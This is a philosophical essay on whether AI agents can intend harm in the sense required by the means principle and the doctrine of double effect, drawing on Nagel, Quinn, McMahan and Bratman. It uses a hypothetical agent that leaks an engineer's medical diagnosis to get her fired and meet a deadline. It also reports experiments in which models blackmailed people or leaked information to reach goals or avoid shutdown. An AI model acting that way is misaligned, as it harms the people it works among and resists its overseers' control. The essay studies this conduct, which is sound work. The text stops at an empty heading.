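# Do AI systems intend harm in the sense that the means principle requires?

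## The rule against harming as a means, and the machines it might bind

The means principle is the moral rule that harming someone as a means to an end is wrong, or at least harder to justify than causing equal harm as a side effect. A side effect here is an outcome that an agent foresees but does not aim at, either for itself or as a means. Many common judgements about war, medicine and punishment rest on this rule. Philosophers usually take it to be about the agent's intentions, which makes it hard to apply to artificial intelligence (AI). AI systems now send messages, run software and carry out long tasks with little supervision, and they can hurt people in doing so, but philosophers and engineers disagree about whether any of these systems intends anything.

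The disagreement matters in practice because one proposal for making AI systems safe is to give them moral rules. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, describes deontological morality as a particularly attractive candidate, partly because it is popular and comparatively easy for engineers to work with. Deontological morality forbids some acts no matter how much good they would do, and the means principle is one of its best-known rules.

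### The principle and the doctrine of double effect

Victor Tadros, a philosopher of criminal law, built a theory of punishment around the means principle in *The Ends of Harm* (2011). He states that a person may pursue a good that causes some lesser harm to others as a side effect, but may not pursue it by using others as the means. Walen quotes and then criticises this statement in *Wrongdoing Without Motives*. Using someone is usually permissible if they have freely given informed consent. Tadros also holds that the rule multiplies the moral weight of a harm, so a large enough benefit can still outweigh it. For example, he would allow killing one person as a means of saving a million.

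The principle descends from an older and longer rule, the doctrine of double effect, according to which an agent may sometimes cause as a foreseen side effect a harm that it would be wrong to intend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces it to Thomas Aquinas, who argued in the thirteenth century that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence provided that he intends to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs. Later Catholic writers turned the idea into a list of conditions. In Joseph Mangan's version of 1949 there are four:

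- the act is good in itself, or at least morally indifferent;
- the agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one;
- the bad effect is not the means by which the good effect comes about;
- the reason for allowing the bad effect is proportionately grave.

The means principle consists of the two middle conditions alone. In traditional Catholic use, the ban on intended killing is absolute. Secular philosophers more often hold the weaker view that a reason good enough to justify a harm as a side effect may not be good enough to justify the same harm as a means.

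Under both versions, harm caused as a side effect must still be proportionate to the good, and plausible versions of the doctrine also require the agent to look for less harmful options. A doctor who treated the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine could not excuse herself by saying that she foresaw the death but did not intend it.

Some computer scientists have tried to build the doctrine of double effect into machines. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) presents it as a way for autonomous agents to settle moral dilemmas. The first condition in the paper's simple version of the doctrine is that the agent does not intend the harmful effects. An engineer who wants a machine to satisfy that condition has to know what it would mean for a machine to intend them.

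### Two bombers

The standard illustration is a pair of wartime pilots. The terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's morale and force a surrender. The tactical bomber destroys a munitions factory to weaken the enemy's army, and foresees that the raid will kill people who live nearby. Bennett, in *Morality and Consequences*, sets the deaths at ten thousand in each raid and makes them equally probable, so any moral difference has to come from what the pilots intend. McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, makes the cases even more alike by having both pilots bomb the same military facility, next to a children's hospital, with the same movements and the same immediate effects. One pilot aims to destroy the facility, while the other bombs it only because an explosion there is the best way to demolish the hospital.

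Neither pilot has to want the deaths for their own sake, and both are sure that civilians will die. Bennett distinguishes the pilots by which of their beliefs explain what they do. The terror bomber flies partly because he expects to kill civilians, but that expectation is not among the tactical bomber's reasons for flying.

Bennett accepts this account of the difference but denies that it matters morally. McMahan, who thinks that intention does matter, estimates that critics like Bennett have probably reduced double effect to a minority position among moral philosophers. The question about AI is therefore partly conditional, namely whether AI systems could break the means principle if the principle is sound.

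### Constraints and agents with aims

A constraint is a moral limit on what an agent may do even when breaking it would produce better results. The usual example is a surgeon with five patients dying of organ failure and one healthy patient whose organs would save them. If only results count, and nothing else is at stake, the surgeon should kill the one. Most people think she must not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) explains that familiar constraints hold even when breaking one would prevent more violations of the same constraint, so an agent may not commit one murder to prevent other people from committing several.

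One traditional justification for such limits appeals to what the agent is trying to achieve. That includes both her intended ends and her intended means, so someone who intends an evil, even for a good purpose, has made that evil one of her aims. Intending a death is different from predicting, risking or causing one. A careless driver can kill someone without intending to, and a would-be murderer who misses has still intended a death.

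As most people understand it, the means principle concerns what an agent aims at, so it seems to apply only to agents with aims. Suppose a landslide crushes a house, killing the family inside, and the wreckage diverts the slide from a school, saving the children there. The landslide did not use the family as a means, because it has no purposes. If an AI system also has no purposes, it can do terrible damage without violating the principle on this reading. Nye (2013), in *Objective Double Effect and the Avoidance of Narcissism*, defends a less common reading, on which the principle depends on how an act's harms and benefits are in fact related, whatever the agent intends. A reading of that type might apply to a machine without aims.

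### Three uses of "intention"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three main uses of the word "intention". People intend to do things later, as when a writer intends to finish an article by the end of the month. They act with a further intention, as when the writer types in order to produce an opening sentence. And they do things intentionally, as when the writer intentionally types these words and perhaps unintentionally wakes the baby. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, whose book *Intention* (1957) shaped the modern discussion, thought it implausible that the word simply has three meanings, and much of the philosophy of intention is an attempt to explain how the uses are related.

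The means principle concerns the intention with which someone acts. It applies to the terror bomber because he drops his bombs in order to kill civilians and thereby force a surrender. It does not matter whether he formed the plan a week earlier or over the target, and someone who plans a raid but never carries it out has harmed nobody.

"Acting intentionally" would be too broad a standard. Anscombe described a man whose job is to pump water into a house's cistern. He learns that the water is poisoned and keeps pumping for his pay. Many philosophers would say that he poisons the household intentionally, although he does not intend to poison anyone, because the poisoning does not help him earn his pay. By the same reasoning, the tactical bomber kills civilians intentionally. A ban on all intentional killing would therefore condemn both the tactical bomber and the terror bomber, but the means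 principle is meant to distinguish between them. Future intentions still matter indirectly, since many philosophers hold that acting with an intention involves the same mental state as having a plan for next week.

### A software agent and an obstacle

Suppose a company sets up a software agent, a program that can read files and send emails without a person approving each step. The company gives it the goal of moving personnel records to a new system by Friday. One engineer has to approve the move, and she refuses. The records include a medical diagnosis that she has kept private. If her manager learns of it, he will dismiss her, and her deputy will then approve the move. There is no other way to meet the deadline. The agent emails the diagnosis to the manager, he dismisses the engineer, and the records move on Friday.

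Nobody told the agent to hurt anyone, and its goal doesn't mention the engineer. Her dismissal removes the obstacle to that goal, just as the civilian deaths force the surrender.

In a variant of the case that corresponds to the tactical bomber, the engineer has approved the move, but the new system will open every medical record to managers. The agent's working notes include a prediction that her manager will read her record and dismiss her, and the agent goes ahead. She loses the same job for the same reason, but the move would have gone just as well if her manager had never looked.

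Experiments have produced behaviour close to the main case. In *Agentic Misalignment*, researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave models from several developers harmless business goals inside simulated firms, along with access to email and sensitive information. Models from every developer turned to blackmail, leaks or similar acts in at least some cases when nothing else would achieve the goal or prevent their replacement. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe models that blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down, and stress that the dilemmas were fictional. These results establish that AI systems can select harmful routes to harmless goals, but leave open whether the systems intended the harm.

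### What the machine computes

Engineers could build the agent in several ways, and what goes on inside it when the email leaves depends on the design.

A planner searches. It contains a model of its surroundings, which predicts what will follow from each action, and a scoring function, which gives each predicted result a number. It generates candidate plans, predicts where each one leads, and carries out the plan with the highest score. If results are uncertain, it computes an expected score for each plan *a*:

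expected score of *a* = sum over possible results *s* of P(*s* | *a*) × U(*s*)

Here P(*s* | *a*) is the probability of the result given the plan, and U(*s*) is the score of that result. In the records case, U might be 1 if the move finishes by Friday and 0 otherwise. Every plan that leaves the engineer in her post then scores 0, and the plan with the email scores 1, so the planner selects it. The planner predicts her dismissal as a step toward the goal. In the variant, the planner may also predict her dismissal, but the score would be the same without it.

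A policy is a function, today usually a neural network, that takes in an observation and gives out a probability for each available action. In reinforcement learning, the policy acts many times, and an algorithm adjusts the network so that actions which led to high reward become more probable. Once trained, the policy does not need to calculate a reward or compare plans when it acts. It might send the email because similar emails led to finished projects in training, and the network may or may not contain anything that represents the dismissal. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) contrasts systems of this type with older symbolic agents, whose programmers wrote beliefs, desires and intentions explicitly into the software, where an investigator could read them. Machine-learned agents plan implicitly and contain no such list.

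Planners and reward-trained policies are both optimising agents. An optimising agent is a system that selects actions because they score highly on some measure, or one that developers trained to select actions because those actions score highly.

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), a sampling procedure picks one, and the process repeats with that token added. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers first train the network on an immense quantity of material, then refine it, often by rewarding outputs that people prefer or that turn out to be correct. Many recent models also write out intermediate reasoning steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. On its own, a language model can only produce text. Asked how to meet the Friday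 deadline, it might write that the deputy would approve the move if the engineer were gone. That sentence describes a means and an end, but the model produced it by the same token-by-token process it would use to write the sentence for a character in a novel.

A language-model agent is a language model connected to software that runs it in a loop and gives it tools such as a memory, a web browser or control of a computer. A user states a goal in ordinary language. The model writes a command, the software executes it and adds the result to the text, and the model computes its next step from the longer text. A plan the model writes early on can therefore become part of the input to everything it does later. The agent in the records case is most naturally understood as a system of this type, and the models in Anthropic's experiments acted in much the same way.

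### Three possible answers

One possible view is that the agent intended to harm the engineer. On this view, it sent the diagnosis in order to get her out of the way, in the same sense that the terror bomber drops bombs in order to kill. A defender of this view has to find states inside the system that function as beliefs and aims. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) treats whether such states exist as largely an empirical question. It mentions that some AI researchers have suggested that AI systems develop "world models", internal representations of their environment of the type that people associate with intentional agents.

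The agent may also have only behaved as if it intended the harm. The same work considers a critic who holds that talk of intentions is a useful heuristic and that the systems are really mechanistic devices. Chess players say that a program "wants" to trade queens, which helps them predict its moves whether or not it wants anything. On this view, the email had the effect a schemer's email would have had, but the agent did not intend the harm.

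The agent may instead have only some features of intention. It might adjust its conduct until the dismissal happens, resending the diagnosis if the first email bounces, but drop the plan when someone slightly rewords its instructions. A person who had made up her mind would carry on. Or it might pursue the dismissal steadily but be unable to report doing so. Whether such an agent can break the means principle depends on which features of intention the principle requires.

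## What sort of intention the rule needs

### Guidance by an evil

Thomas Nagel offered an influential explanation of why aiming at a harm is worse than foreseeing it. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he imagines a car crash on a deserted road. The driver leaves his badly injured friends and finds a house where an old woman is looking after her grandchild. His desperation terrifies her, and she locks herself in the bathroom without telling him where her car keys are. She might tell him if he twisted the child's arm outside the door. His friends stand to lose far more than the child does, yet most people feel a strong reason not to do it.

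Nagel traces that reason to what aiming involves. Someone who aims at an outcome, even only as a means, has to keep track of it and change what he does if it becomes less likely. If twisting the child's arm causes no pain, the driver must twist harder or try the other arm. An outcome he merely foresees does not guide his actions in this way. Nagel adds that an evil by its nature ought to repel people, so if it guides them at all, it should guide them towards getting rid of it. But when the child cries that it hurts, the driver treats this reason to stop as a reason to go on.

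This argument combines three things that occur together in people but might not in a machine. The driver represents the pain, meaning that something in his mind stands for it and changes as it changes. Otherwise he couldn't tell whether to twist harder. The pain also guides him, since he adjusts his grip to produce it. And he has a point of view from which pain is an evil, which is why he senses that he is doing something awful. An automatic clamp around the child's arm could have a sensor that estimates pain and a motor that tightens the clamp until the estimate reaches a set level. The clamp would have a crude representation of pain, and pain would guide what it does, but it would have no point of view from which pain could be bad.

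Which part of aiming at harm makes it wrong depends on whose complaint the principle expresses. If the wrong lies in an agent's struggle against a value it recognises, only an agent that recognises values can commit it, and the clamp is merely dangerous. If the wrong lies in what the child faces, being guided towards harm seems to be enough, because the child faces a clamp that squeezes harder the less it hurts.

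Human cases suggest that the means principle can apply to an agent who doesn't see the harm as bad. A torturer who saw nothing bad in pain would still wrong his victims, and few people would say that his indifference exempted him from the principle. Someone who thinks the agent must see the harm as bad can answer that the torturer could have learned better. McMahan similarly says that when people fail to see the force of a reason, others condemn them for not doing the deliberation they are capable of. That answer doesn't cover a system that has no capacity for such deliberation.

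Nagel also raised an objection to his own argument, and it bears directly on planners. A person who twists the arm only as a means seems to be guided by the overall good, including his friends' rescue, rather than by the pain. Nagel grants that the choice looks this way from outside, where someone picks the best of the possible states of the world, as if answering a multiple-choice test. But he replies that people also act from a particular position within the world, and from there the immediate aim is to cause pain.

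A planner that ranks complete plans by expected score is close to a purely detached chooser. Whether it has anything corresponding to the immediate aim depends on how it carries out the plan. If the records agent checks whether the engineer has gone, and sends a second email when she hasn't, her dismissal guides its actions. If it sends one email and never checks the result, her dismissal affected only the search that picked the email.

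Bennett doubts that guidance has any moral weight. He considers a raid expected to kill a single civilian. If she survived, the terror bomber would have a reason to drop another bomb, while the tactical bomber might be glad. Bennett argues that this difference should matter to her only if she has some chance of surviving, but the means principle is supposed to hold even when her death is certain. He adds that the tactical bomber also uses all his skill to stay on a course that includes her death, evading air defences and repairing his bomb-aiming equipment, for as long as he has any reason to.

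Even if the victim is certain to die, the two pilots still differ in what they would do if she survived. A defender of Nagel can say that this readiness is objectionable, just as being ready to betray a friend is objectionable even if the occasion never arises. But given Bennett's reply, the defender must base the moral difference on this readiness alone, not on any extra danger to the victim.

### The problem of closeness

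Nagel's argument assumes that the evil itself guides the agent. Bennett argues that, on the best account of intention he can find, even the terror bomber does not aim at anyone's death. He begins with a test on which a pilot intends the deaths if he would have been less likely to fly had he believed that no civilians would die. The result depends on which other beliefs change. If no others change, the terror bomber still expects the raid to break morale, and both pilots fly. If the pilots revise every belief causally connected with the deaths, neither flies, because the terror bomber no longer expects morale to break and the tactical bomber is sure that nobody can destroy the factory without killing its neighbours. The pilots differ only if they revise their beliefs about the results of the deaths but not about the causes. The terror bomber then expects no collapse of morale and does not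 fly, while the tactical bomber still expects to destroy the factory and flies.

By Bennett's test, the terror bomber intends only that people be lifeless for a period, and the permanence of their deaths is a side effect. His plan requires their bodies to be inoperative for long enough to convince the enemy that they are dead, and it requires the enemy to keep believing this until the surrender. If everyone then came back to life, the plan would have worked just as well. Philosophers call this the closeness problem, because an agent can claim to intend something very close to the harm but not the harm itself. Bennett finds the test's result absurd and suspects that the idea of a harm "intended as a means" is too unstable to support a basic moral distinction.

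McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, points out that very few plans strictly require a person to die or suffer, so an agent that described its aims narrowly enough could almost always escape the principle's prohibition.

Philippa Foot had already discussed a case of this type, which *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp 1993) quotes at length. A fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, water is rising behind him, and the trapped cavers have a stick of dynamite. Foot thought it would be ridiculous for them to say that they only wanted to blow him into small pieces, not to kill him. An obvious response is that anything close enough to what an agent intends also counts as intended, but Foot conceded that it would be hard to say how close is close enough.

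McMahan adds that the response rules out acts that defenders of double effect want to permit. Followers of Aquinas say that a woman who stops a murderous attacker with a flame-thrower may intend only to incapacitate him. If killing is too close to incapacitating for her to intend one without the other, they lose their justification for self-defence.

The records agent has an even stronger excuse than the terror bomber. It needs the engineer out of the approval process only until Friday, and its plan would work even if she didn't feel humiliated, lose her income or stay out of work. The records would still have moved if her manager had apologised and rehired her on Saturday.

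### Quinn's repair

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, revised the doctrine so that this excuse no longer helps. His version applies when an agent deliberately involves someone in something because their involvement will serve the agent's purpose, and they come to harm as a result. The agent need not intend the harm. Quinn calls this direct agency, and he thinks it needs a stronger justification than equally harmful indirect agency, in which the agent has no such use for the victims. The terror bomber intends his bombs to explode on the civilians, and the explosions kill them, so his agency is direct whether or not he also intends them to stay dead. The tactical bomber's agency is indirect because he has no use for the civilians. Quinn finds direct agency offensive because it presumes that the victim is available for the agent's purposes.

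Fischer and his co-authors argue that Quinn draws the line in the wrong place. In one example, Jack wants to be alone with Mary in the library, so he sends Sam to a coffeehouse by making up a story about music there. Jack knows that drunk drivers are racing in the area and foresees that one of them will kill Sam, and one does. Jack wants Sam out of the library but gains nothing from his death, so his motives are much like the tactical bomber's. Yet Jack involved Sam in the trip for his own purposes and Sam died as a result, so Jack's agency counts as direct on Quinn's account.

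Quinn could require the harm to come from exactly the feature that serves the agent's purpose. Jack's agency would then be indirect, because the feature that served his purpose, Sam's absence from the library, did not kill Sam. But the terror bomber's agency would also be indirect, because only the appearance of death serves his purpose, and so the closeness problem would return.

Fischer and colleagues also doubt the moral importance of Quinn's distinction. Suppose a bomb is about to destroy some valuable books. In one version, the books' owner sends Mary, who knows nothing about the bomb, to carry it away, and it kills her. In another, the owner puts the bomb on the table where Mary is working and runs. Only the first owner uses her, but the second seems to have no better justification. Reibetanz (1998), in *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect*, argues that people can do some of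 the things double effect is meant to permit for the very reasons Quinn finds objectionable, so his rationale rules out too much.

McMahan thinks Quinn's proposal is the most promising one but wants to change it. Suppose a man asks his rich uncle to go out in the rain and roll up the car windows, and lightning kills the uncle, a one-in-a-million chance. This innocent request would seem to count as direct agency. Quinn avoids that result by restricting the doctrine to acts that would violate the victim's rights whatever the agent intended. But the restricted doctrine also excludes the case of a nephew who sends his uncle out hoping lightning will strike him.

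McMahan's own version requires the agent to intend some effect on the victim. The effect must be bad in itself, or the agent must believe that it is bad under another description or likely to cause serious harm. The terror bomber meets this condition because he knows that bombs seriously harm people. Other facts, such as the victim's consent, can cancel the objection.

These repairs change what an investigator would have to find in a machine. On the strict view, the records agent breaks the principle only if something in it represents the harm to the engineer and that representation guides its choices. On Quinn's view, the agent only has to represent her as someone whose removal would help it reach its goal, and send the email to get her removed, which it could do without understanding what it means to lose a job.

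Quinn's standard still requires the agent's plan to involve a person. A program that tracks only a database field reading "approval refused", and has learned that messages of a certain type tend to change it, arguably has no such plan. McMahan's version also requires the agent to believe that removing the engineer will hurt her. A language model can easily write that dismissal hurts people, but that doesn't establish that any such belief was active when it chose to send the email.

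### Whether intentions bear on permissibility

Some philosophers think that an agent's intentions have no bearing on what it may do. Thomson (1991), in *Self-Defense*, imagines a pilot who asks in advance whether he may drop his bombs. She writes that it would be very odd to tell him that it depends on what he would be intending, as if he had to look inward to find out. McMahan replies that most people throughout history have seen nothing odd in saying that whether an act is permissible can depend on the intention behind it, and that they have not supposed the person should decide by inspecting his own intentions. People who want to act permissibly usually don't settle their intentions until they have answered the moral question. A pilot who already plans to kill children as a means of causing terror might be asking whether he may bomb for that reason, and the answer is no.

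Frugé (2019), in *Possible intentions and the doctrine of double effect*, quotes another of Thomson's cases, in which a patient is in terrible pain that only a lethal dose will relieve. The only doctor available would inject it in order to kill. Double effect seems to imply that she may not give the injection and the patient must go on suffering, which Thomson thinks cannot be right. As Cavanaugh explains in *Anscombe, Thomson, and Double Effect*, Thomson holds that the distinction between intending and foreseeing helps people evaluate agents but has no place in evaluating acts. Bennett similarly reserves intention for judging people's past conduct and leaves it out of the rules that guide decisions. If Thomson and Bennett are right, evidence that the records agent intended the dismissal would reveal what sort of system it is, and perhaps what it would do next, but would not make the email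 any less permissible.

T. M. Scanlon also rejects double effect in his book *Moral Dimensions*. He argues that permissibility concerns options an agent can choose between, and that people cannot choose what to see as a reason. Suppose a woman saves a man she hates, only because his death would leave money to her political rival. She can't choose a better reason, so if it were wrong to save him for this one, she would not be permitted to save him at all, and clearly she is.

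McMahan answers that the principle forbids acting for wrongful reasons but does not require admirable ones. Keeping money from a rival by saving a life is not wrongful. He also argues that Scanlon's view excuses too much. Suppose someone could save a stranger with trivial sacrifice, but the only reason to do so is her need, which he cannot see as a reason. If people can be required to do only what they can choose to do in Scanlon's sense, he does nothing wrong by letting her die.

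Frances Kamm argues that the terror bomber's victims have no right that he hold back merely because his reason is bad, when another pilot could permissibly have dropped the same bombs. In reply, McMahan describes a man whose enemy is about to murder him. A passer-by could prevent the murder only by firing a gun whose recoil would break several of her bones, so she may let him die. Instead she shoots the man herself, because the murderer might damage organs that could save other people. He would have died at about the same time anyway, so her act leaves him no worse off, yet he seems to have a right that she not kill him. McMahan suggests that if a fact about what the agent does can matter without making the victim worse off, a fact about what she intends might matter too.

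FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, defends double effect by distinguishing types of act from particular instances. As Frugé sets out the view, an act is permissible if a good agent could do something of that type for a sufficiently good reason without intending harm. Thomson's doctor may therefore give the injection whatever her own aims are, because another doctor could give it simply to relieve pain. Frugé objects that someone could also give it in order to kill. If possible good intentions make an act permissible, possible bad ones should make it impermissible, so the same act would be both permissible and impermissible. A defender can answer that one adequate justification is enough to permit an act, even if there are also bad reasons for doing it.

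On FitzPatrick's version, the records agent's own state of mind doesn't matter. Nobody could send the diagnosis to the manager for the sake of the Friday deadline without relying on the engineer's dismissal, so the email is impermissible whether a person or a program sent it.

### Acting because of an effect

Kamm also distinguishes acting in order to cause an effect from acting because the effect will occur. In *Intricate Ethics* (2007) she describes a host who wants to give a party so that she and her friends can have fun. The party will leave a mess, and she would not hold it if she had to clean up alone. But she expects her friends to feel indebted to her and help. She gives the party because they will feel indebted, but not in order to make them feel indebted. Bennett's test would count the indebtedness as intended, because the host would have been less likely to give the party if she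 hadn't expected it.

The host expects the feeling of indebtedness and relies on it, but takes no steps to produce it. If she were aiming at it, she might make a point of mentioning how much the food cost.

Kamm applies this distinction to the Loop case. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a side track. The side track loops back towards the five, so the trolley will still kill them unless it hits a man trapped on the loop, whose body will stop it. Kamm holds that the bystander can turn the trolley because it will hit the man, but not in order to hit him. McMahan finds this case virtually indistinguishable from pushing a man into the trolley's path. He imagines that, after throwing the switch, the bystander discovers she can free the man in time. If she refuses because she needs his body, her refusal is guidance in Nagel's sense, and it is hard to maintain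 that she was merely relying on the collision.

A software agent could also rely on a harm without aiming at it. Suppose that starting the move opens medical records to managers, and that the agent needs the engineer's approval only for the last step, on Thursday. She plans to refuse. The agent starts the move because it predicts that her manager will read her record and dismiss her by Wednesday. If she stayed, her refusal would waste the effort.

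If an experimenter removed the prediction and the agent stopped, that would show that its choice depended on the dismissal. To learn whether the agent was acting to bring about the dismissal, she would have to see what it does if the manager never looks at the record, for example whether it just waits or sends him the file.

### Using someone without intending to

Other philosophers keep the means principle but make it a rule about the victim's rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on deontological ethics describes an influential version on which people have a right not to have their bodies, labour or talents used without their consent to produce good results. The test is whether the good would have come about without the victim. In the ordinary trolley case, the side track doesn't loop back, and diverting the trolley would save the five even if the man on that track had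 never existed. The bystander may therefore divert it even if she hates him and throws the switch to kill him, though her intention makes her more culpable. In the Loop case, the man's body is needed to stop the trolley, so she may not divert it, whatever she intends.

A purely causal rule has trouble with cases where a harm unexpectedly produces the good result. In *The Double Failure of 'Double Effect'*, Roughley supposes that the tactical bomber destroys a munitions depot and kills some children nearby, and that the enemy surrenders only because of the children's deaths. If a means is whatever actually produces the good result, the raid was impermissible but would have been permissible had it achieved nothing. Roughley calls this reading absurd and prefers one on which a harm is a means only if the agent takes it to be one.

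A less drastic solution is to ask how, at the time of the act, the good could be expected to come about. The encyclopedia's version already does something like this when it assesses blame for risky conduct, since it discounts an expected benefit by the perceived risk that the benefit will come about through using someone. The encyclopedia also notes that the idea of "using" may refer to the agent's intention. If it does, these theories still depend on intention.

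They also need to say what it means for a plan to work through the victim. One test asks whether the good would have come about without her. By this test, the records agent does not use the engineer, because nobody would have been blocking the move if she had never existed. Some philosophers call harm that removes an obstacle like her "eliminative", and harm that takes advantage of the victim's presence "opportunistic". A broader test asks whether the plan works through something that happens to the victim. The email clearly fails this test, since the records move on time only because the engineer loses her job. The terror bomber fails both tests.

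Whichever test is right, the question about machine minds matters much less. An investigator would need to know what the agent did, what effects were likely and how the harm was connected to the goal. She could work this out from logs and simulations without deciding whether the agent had intentions. She would still need some account of what counts as an action, since nobody thinks a landslide violates rights. The agent's state of mind could also still affect whether anyone should blame it.

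### What the principle might require

Theories of intention often ask for further features, such as the settled commitment that Michael Bratman describes, but the arguments above do not rely on them. They support six candidate requirements, which run from the least demanding for the agent's mind to the most demanding:

1. Causal route: the good can be expected to come about through what happens to the victim. The agent needs no mental states.
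2. Dependence: the agent represents what will happen to the victim, and would have been less likely to act if it had not expected this to happen.
3. Guidance: the agent also adjusts what it does in order to bring about the victim's involvement. This is close to Quinn's standard.
4. Guidance with foresight: the agent also predicts that the involvement will harm the victim, as McMahan's version normally requires.
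5. Guidance by the harm: the agent adjusts what it does to secure the harm itself, and not just something close to it.
6. Recognition: the agent also has a point of view from which the harm counts as an evil, like the driver in Nagel's example.

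## Bratman's planning theory applied to optimising agents

People who intend to do something have usually settled the question of whether to do it, and they tend not to reopen it without reason. None of the six requirements mentions this commitment. Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* treats this resistance to reconsideration as a defining feature of intention. On his planning theory, intentions are parts of plans, which direct later reasoning and rule out conflicting options. If the means principle concerns intention in this sense, a machine that never commits itself to anything could harm people for its purposes without breaking the principle.

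### Why intentions are not strong desires

An older approach explains intention with beliefs and desires alone. A woman raises her arm with the intention of hailing a cab if she wants a cab, believes that raising her arm will get her one, and raises it because of both. Bratman calls this a "glue theory" because it treats intention as only the right relation between the action, the desire and the belief. It works less well for intentions about the future, because there is no action yet.

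The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* describes someone who can take one vacation a year and finds Poughkeepsie and Daytona Beach equally desirable. Deciding on Daytona Beach needn't make her want to go there any more than she did before, but it settles where she will go, so she can book a hotel. Even a strong desire doesn't settle what to do, since a man can badly want a cigarette and intend not to have one.

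Bratman gives two reasons why people need intentions about the future. Deliberation takes time, so it helps to do some of it in advance. People also have to coordinate with others and with their own later actions.

Bratman's example is an intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday. The plan is partial, because he has not yet decided how to get from his hotel to the airport. He could take the afternoon limousine, but he has already planned to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules it out. That leaves a cab or a bus after the meeting, and he compares them for speed, convenience and cost. Two demands shape this reasoning. His plans must be consistent with each other and with his beliefs, and he must work out enough of the means in time to carry them out, which Bratman calls means-end coherence. Neither demand applies to desires, since a person can reasonably want to go to a party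 and also want to stay at home.

Intentions must also be fairly stable, or they would be useless for coordination. Suppose a woman has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and finds at the door that the tickets cost more than she expected. She might change her mind if she reconsidered, but thinking takes time, and a change could upset other plans she has made around the evening. Bratman concludes that a person can reasonably act on an intention even if she would reasonably have dropped it had she reconsidered. Whether people reconsider is usually a matter of habit, and he counts those habits as reasonable if they serve people's desires well enough in the long run. Some discoveries, such as learning that the theatre has burned down, do oblige a person to reconsider.

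The philosopher Donald Davidson compared an intention about the future to an interim report on which action looks best given present beliefs. On that view, an agent has no general reason to stick to the intention once those beliefs turn out to be wrong. Bratman thinks this leaves out the pressure to keep intentions stable, but Davidson's account describes some machines well.

### Three marks of an intended harm

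Di Nucci's *Double Effect and Terror Bombing* quotes at length Bratman's version of the two bombers, in which the terror bomber targets a school. The tactical bomber, whom Bratman calls Strategic Bomber, knows that his raid will destroy a school next to the munitions plant, and he has worried a lot about it.

Bratman's theory gives three ways to tell the pilots apart. An agent that intends a harm reasons about how to bring it about, rules out plans that would prevent it, and adjusts what it does to keep it on track. The terror bomber has to find out when the school will be full. If a second mission that morning would lead the enemy to evacuate the children, he has to give up one of the missions. If the children move to another building, he changes his target. The tactical bomber doesn't have to do any of this, and he can fly the second mission and be glad about the evacuation.

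In *Contrastive Intentions*, Peet (2022) applies the marks to Ben, whom a billionaire pays three million dollars to fill a house with poisonous gas. Ben discovers a family inside and keeps pumping in gas. He kills them knowingly, but he is under no pressure to find a method that guarantees their deaths, he has no reason to avoid options that would save them, and he isn't trying to kill them.

The marks do not solve the closeness problem, because they apply to whatever is in the plan, and the terror bomber may plan only for the children to appear dead.

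Bratman also accepts a principle that seems to undo the contrast between the pilots. He holds that a clear-headed agent who has seriously considered a side effect should treat the choice as one about a whole scenario that includes both the act and the effect. The tactical bomber has considered the deaths, so he decides on a raid that includes them. If people intend everything they decide on, he intends the deaths. Bratman avoids this conclusion by denying that people always do. Peet instead treats intentions as comparative. Ben intends to kill the family rather than stop pumping, but he does not intend to kill them rather than let them live.

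This puzzle matters for planners because they choose whole scenarios, including any harms. If choosing a scenario meant intending everything in it, a planner would intend every side effect it predicted, and the means principle could not distinguish between the two versions of the records case. The marks separate intended effects from merely predicted ones, since a predicted effect can be part of the chosen scenario without influencing any later step.

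An agent's plan is also different from its character. Di Nucci quotes Bratman's remark that the tactical bomber might have been just as ready to bomb the school if that had been his only bombing option. The records agent is similar, since the same program, with the same scoring function, sends the email in the main case and goes ahead with the move in the variant. If it intends harm in only one case, the difference lies in its plan.

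### Programs with an entry labelled "intention"

Bratman's theory influenced computer science. In the 1980s he worked with two AI researchers, Israel and Pollack, on a design for a planning agent, which they set out in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988). The design became the model for a family of programs known as belief-desire-intention agents. Rao and Georgeff (1995) describe beliefs as the system's information, desires as its motivation and intentions as the results of its deliberation.

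Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* describes the 1988 design. The program stores beliefs, desires, a library of possible plans, and intentions organised into plans. One component searches for ways to fill in the current plan. A filter removes options that conflict with the plan, and a deliberation component compares the rest and adds its choice to the plan. A filter override can let a conflicting option through if it seems important enough. The override has to require less computation than deliberation, because otherwise the program might as well deliberate about everything.

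Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette tested the design in a simulated world called Tileworld, where an agent earns points by pushing tiles into holes on a grid. Their agent keeps working on its chosen hole unless another is worth more by a set margin. With a margin of 5, an agent heading for a 10-point hole ignores one worth 12 but reconsiders for one worth 20. In a later variant, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff compared agents that reconsidered at every tick with agents that reconsidered only after finishing. The agents that waited did better when the world changed slowly, and the others did better when it changed very fast.

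These programs contain entries that their designers call intentions. Bratman explains intention by its roles in reasoning and action, so there is a strong case that an entry that plays those roles is an intention. The name is no evidence, since a programmer could change it without changing the agent's behaviour. Some philosophers object that human intentions are combinations of beliefs and desires. Cariani replies that this hardly matters for AI, because intentions can play a distinct role in a program whatever they consist of.

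A more serious doubt is whether the plan represents the harm. Suppose the records agent's plan contains the entry "engineer dismissed". The entry might fully play the roles Bratman describes, filtering options and resisting reconsideration, while representing only a change in a staff database. Its playing those roles would show that the agent is committed to something, but not that it is committed to a person losing her job.

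### Choice with commitment

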